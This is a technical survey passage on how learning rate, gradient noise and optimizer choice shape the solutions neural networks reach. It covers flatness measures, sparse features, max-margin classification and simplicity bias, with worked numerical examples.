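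Researchers have designed measures for such comparisons that rescaling doesn't change. Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed in 2021, multiplies the curvature of the loss in the last layer's weights by products of those weights. In the example, the curvature with respect to b is a², so the measure is a²b², which is 1 for both pairs. The Fisher–Rao norm multiplies each weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. If rescaling makes a weight ten times larger, its slope becomes ten times smaller and the product stays the same.

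A flatness measure corrected for one kind of rescaling may still vary between networks that make the same predictions. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined an upper bound on relative flatness that researchers use as a proxy because it is easier to compute. The proxy is proportional to the sum of the squared weights in the classifier's last layer. Adding the same number to every class's weights changes this sum but not the predicted probabilities, because all the scores rise equally. With two classes and one feature, the weight pairs (1, −1), (2, 0) and (101, 99) give identical probabilities, but their sums of squares are 2, 4 and 20,002. A training penalty based on the proxy can therefore push networks with identical predictions toward different functions. Subtracting the average weight over the classes fixes this by turning all three pairs into (1, −1).

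### Sharpness as a predictor of generalization

Even an invariant measure may not predict test accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularized networks are often sharper yet more accurate, including when sharpness is measured by the Fisher–Rao norm or relative flatness. Their evidence includes 240 minima each for ResNet-18 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10, with two learning rates, two batch sizes and ten random seeds. In this collection, flatter minima went with smaller generalization gaps among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with data augmentation and sharpness-aware minimization, a method designed to find flat minima. Pooling different training recipes can therefore hide or reverse a trend that holds within one of them.

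A smaller experiment suggests that the invariant measures can be high because the task requires a certain boundary, as well as because the network has memorized noise. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a three-layer network to separate points on two concentric circles, and moved the circles closer together in ten steps, with 100 runs at each step. Every run classified all the test points correctly, but both measures rose as the gap narrowed. At each step, the correct boundary is a closed curve between the circles, so the number of decision regions need not change, but a narrower gap requires the scores to change over a shorter distance. When they randomized some of the labels instead, the boundary became irregular, test accuracy fell, and relative flatness reached values orders of magnitude higher (despite its name, a high value means a sharp minimum).

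Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, argue that the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian are not enough to explain generalization. At large learning rates, training may never settle at a point, and the weights wander over a set. Each step stretches small differences between two runs in the directions where the curvature exceeds 2/η and shrinks them in most others. The set's effective dimension depends on the balance between stretching and shrinking, and therefore on all the eigenvalues. They prove a bound on the worst generalization gap in the set, which increases with this dimension, and test it on fully connected networks and transformers.

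The amount of data also changes which minima count as flat. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, trained networks on different fractions of a dataset and compared them on the loss surface of the smallest fraction. They measured the volume around each minimum by moving the weights in 500 random directions until the loss exceeded 0.1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on the smallest fraction had the largest volumes and the lowest test accuracy. Networks trained on more data also fitted the small set and generalized far better, but their minima had much smaller volumes on its loss surface, and training on the small set alone never reached them.

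So the flattest minimum for a small dataset is not the best one, but a minimum with small volume doesn't necessarily generalize well either. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labeled examples to the training data, the resulting minima also had small volumes and generalized worse than those from the original data. When they kept the dataset fixed and varied only the batch size, minima with larger volumes had higher test accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues.

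## Sparse features: what large noisy steps do to neurons

Large noisy steps limit how sharp a minimum training can settle in. During training, they can also shrink weights that are not needed to fit the data and switch off many hidden units. The network then has sparse features, meaning that only a few hidden units respond to any given input.

### Weights that are products

The simplest model with this behavior is the diagonal linear network, $f(x) = \sum_j u_j v_j x_j$. It computes the same functions as a linear model with weights $\beta_j = u_j v_j$, but gradient descent updates $u$ and $v$ instead of $\beta$. The network is a sum of copies of the model $f(x) = abx$, one per input, which share a single error.

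Let r be the error on the current training example, the prediction minus the label, and take half the squared error as the loss. The slope of the loss is $r x_j v_j$ for $u_j$ and $r x_j u_j$ for $v_j$. With a batch size of 1, one step of SGD gives

$$u_j + v_j \to (1-\delta_j)(u_j+v_j), \qquad u_j - v_j \to (1+\delta_j)(u_j-v_j), \qquad \delta_j = \eta\, r\, x_j.$$

The noise therefore scales with the parameters, and a coordinate with $u_j = v_j = 0$ does not move. The weight $\beta_j$ is a quarter of the difference between the squares of $u_j+v_j$ and $u_j-v_j$. If $\delta_j$ keeps the same sign, one of these two numbers grows and the other shrinks, so the weight grows in size. If $\delta_j$ keeps changing sign, both numbers shrink, because a 10% cut followed by a 10% rise leaves 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of the original. After 100 such pairs of steps, both are at 37% of their starting size, and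 $\beta_j$ is at 13%.

The shrinkage also affects which solution training reaches. As in the model abx, gradient flow keeps $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ constant, while each finite step multiplies it by $1-\delta_j^2$. Its size controls how sparse the solution is. For the single training example that requires β₁ + 2β₂ = 5, an ordinary linear model initialized at zero ends at (1, 2). Gradient flow on the diagonal network, starting with v = 0, ends at the following points.

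| Starting value of each u | Final (β₁, β₂) | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.92, 2.04) | 2.96 |
| 0.2 | (0.16, 2.42) | 2.58 |
| 0.02 | (0.02, 2.49) | 2.51 |

Smaller starting values lead closer to (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which uses only one input. But very small starting values make training slow, because the gradient is zero at u = v = 0.

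Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved for a continuous model of SGD that the noise has the same effect as smaller starting values. To leading order, the noise multiplies $u_j^2 - v_j^2$ by $\exp(-\eta^2\sum_t r_t^2 x_{t,j}^2)$, with the sum taken over steps t. The more slowly the errors fall, the larger the sum and the sparser the solution. They tested this on 40 examples with 100 random inputs, only five of which affected the label. After running SGD, they calculated the equivalent starting values, and full-batch gradient descent from those values ended at nearly the same solution.

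### Large steps without noise

In full-batch training, $\delta_j$ contains the average of $r x_j$ over all examples, so much of the randomness cancels before it can cause shrinkage. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the label is x₁ + x₂ + x₃. At β = 0, the average of $\delta_j^2/\eta^2$, which sets the rate of shrinkage, is as follows.

| | Inputs 1 to 3 | Every other input |
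|---|---|---|
| One random example per step | 5 | 3 |
| Full batch, very many examples | 1 | 0 |

With single examples, all coordinates shrink at similar rates, so the solution becomes sparser. With the full batch, only the three needed coordinates shrink. This penalizes weight on those inputs more than weight on the others, so the solution spreads to inputs that do not matter.

Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) derived this difference for finite step sizes in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*. They found that the total shrinkage grows with η/B for Gaussian inputs, but that its distribution over the coordinates depends on the noise. They supported the second point partly by observing that the first few steps largely determine the distribution. In an experiment with 20 examples and 30 inputs, only three of which mattered, raising the learning rate lowered the test error of SGD but raised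 that of full-batch gradient descent.

The contrast was greatest just below the learning rate at which training diverges. At these learning rates, the sharpness at the sparse solution exceeds 2/η, so full-batch gradient descent cannot settle on it. Only the needed coordinates are far from zero, so only they oscillate, and the oscillation pushes them toward zero. In this model, training ends at a flatter minimum, with sharpness just below 2/η and a higher test error than the sparse solution.

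Large full-batch steps can still help in other models. *Implicit bias by large learning rate*, a blog post with code, trains a network with 100 hidden units that square their inputs. The label is the square of one of 30 random inputs, and there are 200 training examples. The test error was 0.40 at learning rates up to 0.03 and fell at higher rates. The network nearly solved the task at rates just below 0.096, where training began to diverge. According to the post, this result is fragile when the number of hidden units or the scale of the starting weights changes.

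The convergence proofs of Pesme and colleagues and of Even and colleagues require fairly small learning rates. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the learning rate fixed, on a suitable scale, while the number of inputs d grows. SGD uses a new Gaussian example at every step. As d increases, the randomness averages out, and the test error and the trace of the Hessian follow curves that a deterministic equation predicts. The deviation from these curves shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d. Simulations matched the theory even at learning rates too large for convergence. Larger steps made the error spike while the curvature dropped, much like the catapult effect.

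With unlimited new data, however, only one β gives zero error if every input varies. The analysis therefore describes how SGD reaches that solution, but not why it reaches one solution rather than another when data are scarce.

### Label noise and drift along a valley

Once the network fits every example exactly, the gradient noise vanishes and SGD stops, even if a sparser or flatter solution lies nearby. Label noise prevents this by adding a new random number to each label at every step.

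In the model f(x) = abx with the example x = 1, y = 1, every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly. If the label noise has variance σ², the squared error stays at about σ² on average, so each step multiplies a² − b² by about 1 − η²σ². With σ = 1, this difference halves about every 69 steps at η = 0.1 and every 6,900 steps at η = 0.01. A network that starts at (a, b) = (2, ½) drifts toward (1, 1), and its sharpness falls from 4.25 to 2. Drift along the curve ab = 1 thus takes on the order of 1/η² steps, whereas fitting the data takes on the order of 1/η.

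*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) analyzed this drift for general networks. Across the valley, noise pushes the weights away from the floor and curvature pulls them back, so they stay at a typical distance of order √η. This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull toward its center. Along the floor, nothing pulls the weights back, so the effect of even a small average force accumulates. This force points toward places where the outputs respond less to the weights.

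Their proof covered only movements too small to change the network's predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended it to long distances. Starting near a perfect fit, label-noise SGD comes close to a point where the gradient of the following loss is nearly zero:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{B}\,R(\theta), \qquad R(\theta) = -\frac{1}{2\eta}\sum_i \log\left(1 - \frac{\eta\lambda_i}{2}\right).$$

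The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure curvature. Each term of R is about λ_i/4 when λ_i is small, but it grows without limit as λ_i approaches 2/η. With η = 0.1, a curvature of 1 contributes 0.26, a curvature of 10 contributes 3.5, and a curvature of 19 contributes 15. A larger learning rate strengthens the whole penalty and shifts more of it to the sharpest directions.

They tested the theory on ResNet18 and CIFAR-10, starting from two networks that already classified every training image correctly. The first had been trained with full batches and had a test accuracy of 76%. The second had been trained on random labels before the true ones and had a test accuracy of 48%. They trained both with batches of 256, flipping each label with probability 0.2. The first network's test accuracy rose to that of ordinary SGD from a random start, and the second's came within one percentage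 point of it. Test accuracy rose as the trace of the Hessian fell.

Label noise also reduced the test error in the blog post's example, from 0.40 to 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.03, but this took 100,000 steps instead of 1,000. Ordinary batch noise is less predictable. Damian and colleagues constructed a case in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever, so it does not always minimize a fixed penalty.

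### A loss plateau that keeps the noise alive

Large learning rates can have a similar effect without artificial label noise. In *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023) rewrote each SGD step as a full-batch step with noisy labels. The noise multiplies the error on the chosen example by N, the number of training examples, and removes the errors on all the others. The variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss, so large steps that keep the loss from falling also keep the noise strong.

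The loss can get stuck above zero even in a model with one weight. Let f(x) = θ²x, let x = 1 and y = 1 for every example, and let the loss be a quarter of the squared error. At a learning rate of 0.9, θ converges to 1. At 1.2, θ ends up jumping between 0.73 and 1.14, and the loss alternates between 0.054 and 0.022. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that this jumping also persists when the inputs vary randomly within a narrow range.

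Pillaud-Vivien and others proved in 2022 that, for a diagonal linear network on such a plateau, noise of constant strength drives the unneeded weights to zero exponentially fast, while the needed ones keep fluctuating around their correct values. Lowering the learning rate then lets the needed weights settle. The training loss can therefore stay flat while the model becomes simpler, and the benefit appears only after the learning rate drops.

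They conjecture that the same thing happens in deep networks. The noise on each parameter is proportional to the slope of the outputs with respect to that parameter, so it should shrink slopes that are not needed to fit the data. A ReLU neuron has zero slopes on examples where it is off, so the noise should favor neurons that are active on few examples.

To test this, they measured the share of hidden units active on an average training example, counting units with nearly identical activity as one. They trained DenseNet-100, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet with batches of 256, and ran similar experiments with ResNets.

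| | Small learning rate | Large learning rate, then a cut |
|---|---|---|
| Test error, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 35% | 12% |
| Test error, DenseNet-100 on CIFAR-100 | 60% | 35% |
| Active units near the output, DenseNet-100 | typically 50–60% | typically 10–20% |

In one set of experiments, the learning rate was cut at different points in training. The longer the loss plateaued before the cut, the sparser the features and the lower the final test error. In a smaller experiment, networks with ten units in each hidden layer were trained on 50 examples labeled by a network with two units per layer. All the networks reached the same training loss, but those with longer plateaus had a lower test loss. The sparsifying effect can also be too strong. On a regression task with 12 points, an even larger learning rate left the network unable to fit the data.

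Noise mattered as well as step size. On diagonal networks, full-batch gradient descent with large steps also reached a plateau, but its solutions were much less sparse and its test loss did not improve.

Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparse features cause the lower test error. Sparse activity alone does not ensure low test error, because the network that memorized noise in the experiment by Liang, Qiao and colleagues also had neurons that were each active on at most 10% of the data. The small-step networks are also a weak baseline. In the small-step ResNet-18, the early and middle layers barely moved from their random starting weights, so part of the gain from large steps may come from learning any features at all, rather than sparse ones.

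### Threshold neurons

Switching neurons off can help a network to ignore noise in its inputs. Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022), in *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, studied a task in which one of 200 input numbers contains a signal of +3 or −3 and all 200 contain Gaussian noise. The label is the sign of the signal, but its position changes from example to example. Their network is

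$$f(x) = a^-\sum_i \max(0, -x_i + b) + a^+\sum_i \max(0, x_i + b).$$

With a⁺ = 1, a⁻ = −1 and b = 0, the score is the sum of all the inputs. If the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 1, the summed noise has a standard deviation of about 14, much larger than the signal of 3. With b = −2, the neurons respond only to inputs with magnitude above 2. The standard deviation of the summed noise from the other 199 inputs then drops to about 1.5, while the signal contributes 1.1 on average. The network therefore needs a negative bias, which makes its units threshold neurons.

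Full-batch gradient descent learned such a bias only when the learning rate was large enough. At learning rates of 0.000025 and 0.00025, b barely moved. At 0.0025, b fell clearly, and both the loss and the sum a⁻ + a⁺ oscillated. Every run had the same product of learning rate and number of steps, so longer training cannot explain the difference.

Ahn and colleagues explained the change with a simplified model of early training, in which the loss depends on A·g(b). Here A is d(a⁻ + a⁺), d is the number of inputs, and g(b) is the average output of a neuron that receives only noise. The loss is lowest at A = 0 for every b, so these minima form a valley. Its walls are steeper where b is higher, because more noise gets through. At b = 0, bouncing between the walls begins when

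$$\eta > \frac{8\pi}{d^2},$$

which is about 0.00063 for d = 200. Each bounce lowers b until the valley is wide enough for gradient descent to settle. At η = 0.0025, the theory requires a final b below about −0.49. Below the critical learning rate, b stays within a distance of order 1/d² from zero.

The proof covers the simplified model, not the full network. In experiments, larger learning rates also lowered the biases of a two-layer network that had to learn the signal directions, and of a ResNet-18 trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10.

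Whether this kind of full-batch oscillation helps depends on which parameters it moves. It harms diagonal networks by shrinking the weights that carry the signal, but it helps here by lowering a bias that lets noise through.

### When noise selects a less obvious solution

Gradient noise does not always lead to the solution that looks simplest. Arditi and colleagues trained a two-layer network, f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x, to reproduce its input from noisy labels. The identity matrix I leaves the signal unchanged, so the obvious solution is W₁ = W₂ = 0. But any invertible first layer works equally well if the second layer undoes it.

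The hidden penalty on batch gradients is not equal for all these solutions. If the first layer stretches coordinate i by a factor s_i, and the labels' noise in that coordinate has variance ν_i, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \left(s_i^2 + \frac{\nu_i}{s_i^2}\right).$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $s_i = \nu_i^{1/4}$. If one coordinate has 16 times as much label noise as another, the first layer stretches it twice as much, and the second layer undoes the stretch. SGD closely followed this rule in networks with 16 inputs. When the noise was equal in all coordinates, the first layer became nearly a rotation or reflection, not necessarily the identity. Weight decay pulled the stretch factors toward 1, but they did not reach 1 when the noise was unequal.

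All these networks compute essentially the same function, so the noise changes only how they represent it. The weights do shrink to zero if each W is a product of two trainable matrices. This happens because the gradient for each matrix is then proportional to the other matrix, as with u and v in the diagonal network, and the noise vanishes only where both are zero. The weights also shrank to zero when Arditi and colleagues put ReLU units between the two matrices.

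## Classification losses: margins, large steps and straight boundaries

Most theorems linking a large learning rate to a simpler function assume squared loss, under which the weights can settle at a minimum. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy. Once a classifier can fit all its training examples, cross-entropy has no minimum, so stability arguments that assume a finite one apply poorly, as *SGD with Large Learning Rates* (2026) points out.

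A linear classifier shows why. It labels an input x as 1 or −1 according to the sign of w·x, where w is the list of weights. For training example i with label $y_i$, the quantity $z_i = y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$ is positive when the classifier is right. With two labels, cross-entropy is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)). If the data are linearly separable, some w makes every $z_i$ positive. Doubling this w doubles every $z_i$ and lowers the loss, so the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without bound. The boundary w·x = 0, however, depends only on the direction of w.

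The curvature shrinks as the weights grow, because each example's curvature contains the factor p(1 − p), which goes to zero as the probability p of the correct label approaches 1. Scaling up the weights along any direction that separates the data therefore makes the loss arbitrarily flat, so the 2/η limit on sharpness rules out no separating boundary here, although it can rule out complicated functions under squared loss.

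### Why training finds the widest margin

The margin of a boundary that separates the data is its distance from the nearest training example. If w has length 1, the margin is the smallest $z_i$. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss, the direction of w converges to the one with the largest margin, although the loss has no explicit margin term.

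This happens because examples near the boundary contribute more to the gradient, and increasingly so as w grows. Example i pulls w along $y_i x_i$ with strength $1/(1 + e^{z_i})$, which is close to $e^{-z_i}$ when $z_i$ is large. If two examples lie at distances 1 and 1.5 from the boundary, the nearer one pulls about 2.5 times as hard when w has length 2, and about 22,000 times as hard when w has length 20. Late in training, only the nearest examples, called support vectors, still move the weights. If one of them is closer than the others, it pulls hardest, and the boundary turns away from it until their distances are equal, which gives the direction with the largest margin.

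Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t),$$

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a z of at least 1. It points in the maximum-margin direction. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, so the first term eventually dominates, but very slowly. If ρ is perpendicular to ŵ and equally long, the weights are 8.2 degrees away from the maximum-margin direction after 1,000 steps and still 4.1 degrees away after a million. Over the same period, the loss falls about a thousandfold. Soudry and colleagues suggest this as a reason why test accuracy can keep improving long after the training error has reached zero.

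Their proof requires a learning rate below the stability threshold, so that the loss falls at every step.

### Large steps on a linear classifier

Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* that gradient descent with any constant learning rate drives the logistic loss to zero and converges to the maximum-margin direction. Their proof assumes that the data are separable and that the support vectors span all the directions in which the data vary.

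Two examples, (0.2, 1) and (0.2, −1), both with label 1, illustrate their proof idea. The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), so we call the first weight the forward weight and the second the sideways weight. The curvature of the loss, summed over both examples, never exceeds 0.5, so the loss falls at every step if η is below 4. With η = 20 and weights starting at (0, 1), training goes as follows.

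| Step | Forward weight | Sideways weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.63 |
| 1 | 4.0 | −8.2 | 7.44 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 10.14 |
| 3 | 12.0 | −8.3 | 5.86 |
| 6 | 23.9 | 11.4 | 6.64 |
| 9 | 35.7 | −9.2 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 39.2 | 8.6 | 1.12 |
| 11 | 41.9 | −4.9 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 42.0 | −4.3 | 0.02 |

At first, the sideways weight overshoots at every step, and one of the two examples is always on the wrong side. But both examples keep pushing the forward weight up, and by step 11 it is large enough to classify both correctly despite the sideways error. From then on the loss only falls, and the sideways weight shrinks toward zero over the next few hundred steps. With η = 1, the loss never rises, but it is still 1.00 after 12 steps.

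The overshoot stays bounded because the slope of the logistic loss with respect to z never exceeds 1 in size. The slope of the exponential loss, e^(−z), has no such limit. Gradient descent behaves similarly under both losses at small learning rates, but Wu, Braverman and Lee proved that at large ones it can diverge under the exponential loss on two examples like these. From the same start with η = 4, the sideways weight goes from 1 to −8.4 and then to about 10,900, while the loss goes from 3.1 to about 2,700 and then to a number with more than 4,000 digits.

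Under the logistic loss, the boundary that training approaches does not depend on the learning rate η. Even the component of the weights perpendicular to the max-margin direction converges to a point that does not depend on η. Since every boundary this model can represent is also straight, a large learning rate cannot select a simpler one.

### The speed gained

The learning rate does change how fast the loss falls. Suppose every example lies at the maximum margin γ and the weights have length s in the best direction. The average loss is then about e^(−γs), and each step adds about ηγe^(−γs) to s. Adding up these steps gives e^(γs) ≈ γ²ηt. The loss after t steps is therefore about 1/(γ²ηt), so a learning rate ten times as large gives about a tenth of the loss.

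A larger learning rate η makes the loss oscillate for longer at the start. In *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) proved that, for a fixed dataset, the oscillation lasts at most a number of steps proportional to η. A learning rate proportional to the total number of steps T then brings the loss down to about 1/T², apart from logarithmic factors. They also constructed a dataset on which the loss after T steps is at least of order 1/T for any constant learning rate that never raises the loss. On that dataset, taking ten times as many steps cuts the loss about a hundredfold with oscillation and about tenfold without it.

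Two papers from 2026 show that the oscillation is much shorter than this bound. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that its length grows at most as a power of log η, so η = 1/ε reaches a loss of ε in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). If the margin is at least 0.71 times the length of the longest input, there is no oscillation, because no example's pull ever reduces another's z. *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression* (Wen, Wen and Teng, 2026) proves that for small margins, with n examples and d inputs, the oscillation lasts on the order of (log η)^(min(n, d) − 2) steps in the worst case. This disproves a conjecture that the length does not depend on η. The conjecture holds with two inputs but fails with three inputs and three examples. The delay comes from examples whose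 pull is almost zero for a while. The other examples keep moving the boundary until a low-pull example is misclassified or nearly so, and the oscillation starts again.

This speed may come with a narrower margin. When η grows in proportion to the number of steps, the 2024 paper's bound on the length of the weights is too loose to prove a good margin for the final classifier, so no one has proved that the fast rate and a wide margin can be guaranteed together.

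Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the loss has a minimum at finite weights. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025), in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*, found that with a weak penalty of strength λ, large learning rates still reduce the number of steps from order 1/λ to order 1/√λ. But the learning rate again has a stability limit, and under further assumptions on the data, rates well above 1/(λ log(1/λ)) diverge from almost every starting point. The penalized loss has only one minimum, so every learning rate that converges gives the same boundary.

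### What large steps leave behind

Real training stops after a finite number of steps, and the learning rate can affect the boundary reached by then. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* by combining the self-stabilization argument of Damian and colleagues with proofs of convergence rates. They begin with the loss e^(−x)y², which forms a valley along the x-axis that widens as x grows. Each gradient descent step adds ηe^(−x)y² to x and multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe^(−x).

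While x is below log η, y changes sign and grows in magnitude at each step. Larger swings in y move x faster toward the wide end of the valley, and once x passes log η the swings shrink. The oscillation then ends for good, because nothing pushes the weights back toward the narrow end. In the valley of Damian and colleagues, the floor slopes toward the narrow end, so the oscillation keeps returning.

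They proved that logistic regression behaves the same way when the data come in mirror-image pairs, and extended the result to multiclass cross-entropy. During the oscillation, the sharpness across the valley falls exponentially. Afterward, the sharpness falls at least as fast as 1/t, and the sideways weights stop growing, then shrink by a constant factor per step, then shrink more slowly as the curvature fades.

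The sideways weights may not vanish if the support vectors do not span the data. Suppose z is 1 per unit of forward weight for the support vectors and 2 for the other examples. The total pull of the support vectors then grows without limit, because it falls as 1/t, while the total pull of the other examples stays finite, because it falls as 1/t². If only the other examples can correct a sideways error, part of it may remain forever.

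Tarmoun and colleagues saw this in an experiment with learning rates from one to three times the initial stability threshold. Larger learning rates left a larger sideways weight and a larger angle to the maximum-margin direction, though this could not be seen in the loss. The angle still eventually goes to zero because the forward weight keeps growing. In other datasets, the leftover error shrank as the learning rate increased, or went up and down. So the learning rate can tilt the boundary of a classifier that stops training early, but a larger learning rate does not consistently increase or decrease the tilt, and the boundary is straight in every case.

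### Two-layer networks

A network can learn curved boundaries, so the learning rate has more ways to affect the result. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Two-Layer Networks*, showed that the two phases also occur in two-layer networks. Once the loss falls below a threshold proportional to 1/η, it decreases at every later step, and the normalized margin (the smallest z divided by the length of the weights) grows almost steadily. Their proof that training reaches the threshold requires linearly separable data and hidden units that never switch off completely, which excludes ReLU.

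They also trained a four-layer network on 6,000 CIFAR-10 images of airplanes and cars. With a learning rate of η = 0.2 the loss oscillated before it fell, and with η = 0.005 it fell throughout. The normalized margin rose and leveled off in both runs, but the large learning rate gave higher test accuracy, which the theorems do not explain.

Sometimes only a straight boundary achieves the widest margin, so this kind of simplicity does not require a large learning rate. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) considers two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which pass on negative inputs at a reduced slope, and data in which every example has a mirror image through the origin with the opposite label. If the data are linearly separable, every network with the largest normalized margin is a linear classifier. Replacing each neuron with a pair that has opposite weights never reduces the margin,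 and the kinks of the pair cancel.

In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, the boundary has to turn. The inputs −1, 0 and 1 have the labels 1, −1 and 1, and the network has two hidden units. If training stays in the region of weights that contains all the perfect classifiers, the score approaches

$$f(x) = (2|x| - 1)\,\log(\eta t) + (1 - |x|)\,\log 3$$

for x between −1 and 1. The boundary is at |x| = 0.43 when ηt = 100, at 0.48 when ηt is a million, and at ½ in the limit. Multiplying the learning rate by ten therefore gives the same boundary in a tenth of the steps. But too large a step can throw the weights into a region where both hidden units are off for every example. The gradient for the hidden weights is zero there, and the network never fits the data.

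### Adam and the bent boundary

Changing the optimizer can alter the boundary more than changing the learning rate. Given a single example (2, 1) with label 1, gradient descent starting from zero weights moves them along (2, 1). Adam rescales the gradient of each weight, so it moves both weights equally, along (1, 1). It therefore relies more than gradient descent on inputs with small gradients.

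Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained a two-layer ReLU network with fixed output weights on three Gaussian clusters in a plane. The cluster labeled −1 is centered at about (−0.61, 0), and the two labeled 1 are centered at (0.46, 0.3) and (0.46, −0.3). The best possible boundary bends around the −1 cluster. Gradient descent learned a nearly straight boundary that depended only on the horizontal input and did not have the largest possible margin. Adam learned a bent boundary closer to the best one.

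The networks were trained on 5,000 examples with cross-entropy, using a learning rate of 0.1 for gradient descent and 0.0001 for Adam, and were compared at similar training loss. The spacing μ is the height of the upper cluster, and the other distances between the clusters are proportional to it.

| Spacing μ | Inputs | Hidden units | Adam's lead in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.32 points |
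| 0.25 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.595 points |
| 0.25 | 20 | 500 | 0.203 points |

The differences in accuracy are small because a straight line already separates these clusters well. Both boundaries divide the plane into two decision regions, so counting regions would not distinguish them. The gradient descent network is simpler because it uses one input instead of two.

Vasudeva and colleagues proved the contrast in a simplified setting, with unlimited data and a loss of −z. The upper and lower clusters contribute opposing gradients to a neuron's vertical weight. Under gradient descent, these gradients come to cancel as the neuron turns toward the horizontal. Adam without momentum takes a full-sized step in the vertical weight however small the remaining gradient, so the neurons with positive output weights end up at 45 degrees to the axis. With a loss of −z, every example has equal influence throughout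 training, so the nearest examples never come to dominate and the maximum-margin argument does not apply.

The gradient descent half of the proof concerns gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, so the straight boundary does not come from a large learning rate. Each experimental comparison used only one learning rate per optimizer, so the experiments do not show how the boundary changes with learning rate.

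The contrast also appeared on MNIST digits, where a colored patch in the corner matched the label during training. On test images with the patch colors swapped, a network trained with SGD agreed with a linear classifier 95.5% of the time, compared with 84% for a network trained with Adam.

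## Simple features, shortcuts and unusual examples

A network that labels colored digits by their color has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when the colors change. Color is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label only during training. Many researchers attribute shortcuts to simplicity bias, the tendency of SGD to favor easily learned patterns.

A network that relies on a simple feature can still compute a complicated function. Suppose that color gives the right label for 97.5% of 60,000 training digits. To fit all of them, a network that relies on color must treat the other 1,500 as exceptions, and some may need small decision regions of their own. A network that uses the shape of the digits relies on a more complicated feature but needs no exceptions, so it may have the simpler decision boundary.

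### Simple functions come first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, tested whether SGD learns simple functions before complicated ones. They trained networks on two-way tasks, such as separating five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five, and compared them with a linear classifier. Let F be the network's label, L the linear classifier's label and Y the correct one. The mutual information I(F; Y) measures how much F reveals about Y. The part of the network's success that the linear classifier explains is

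$$\mu = I(F;Y) - I(F;Y \mid L),$$

where the last term is what F still reveals about Y when L is already known.

Early in training, μ was close to I(F; Y), so the linear classifier explained almost all of the network's success. On the CIFAR-10 task, it explained 80% when the two were equally accurate, whereas a random classifier of the same accuracy would have explained 31%. Later, μ leveled off but did not fall, even when the network memorized its training data, so the network kept what it had learned first.

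This result concerns the network's predictions, and Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the decision boundary may be very complex even while a linear classifier explains the network's performance. They used a fairly small learning rate throughout, so they did not test the effect of changing it.

Later theory describes the stages of learning for functions that depend on only a few of d inputs. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that the required computation grows as a power of d. The exponent depends on the function's leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs that the network must learn together. The paper proves a version of this for two-layer networks with Gaussian inputs.

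### Ignoring a more complex feature

A network that learns a simple feature first may never learn the others. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the labels as well as possible using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, whose values alternate between the two labels over five intervals, needs four.

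Researchers built examples with 50 features, one linear and 49 5-slab, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. After training networks on these examples, they shuffled the values of some features across examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 slab features left it essentially unchanged. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab features.

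The same thing happened with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

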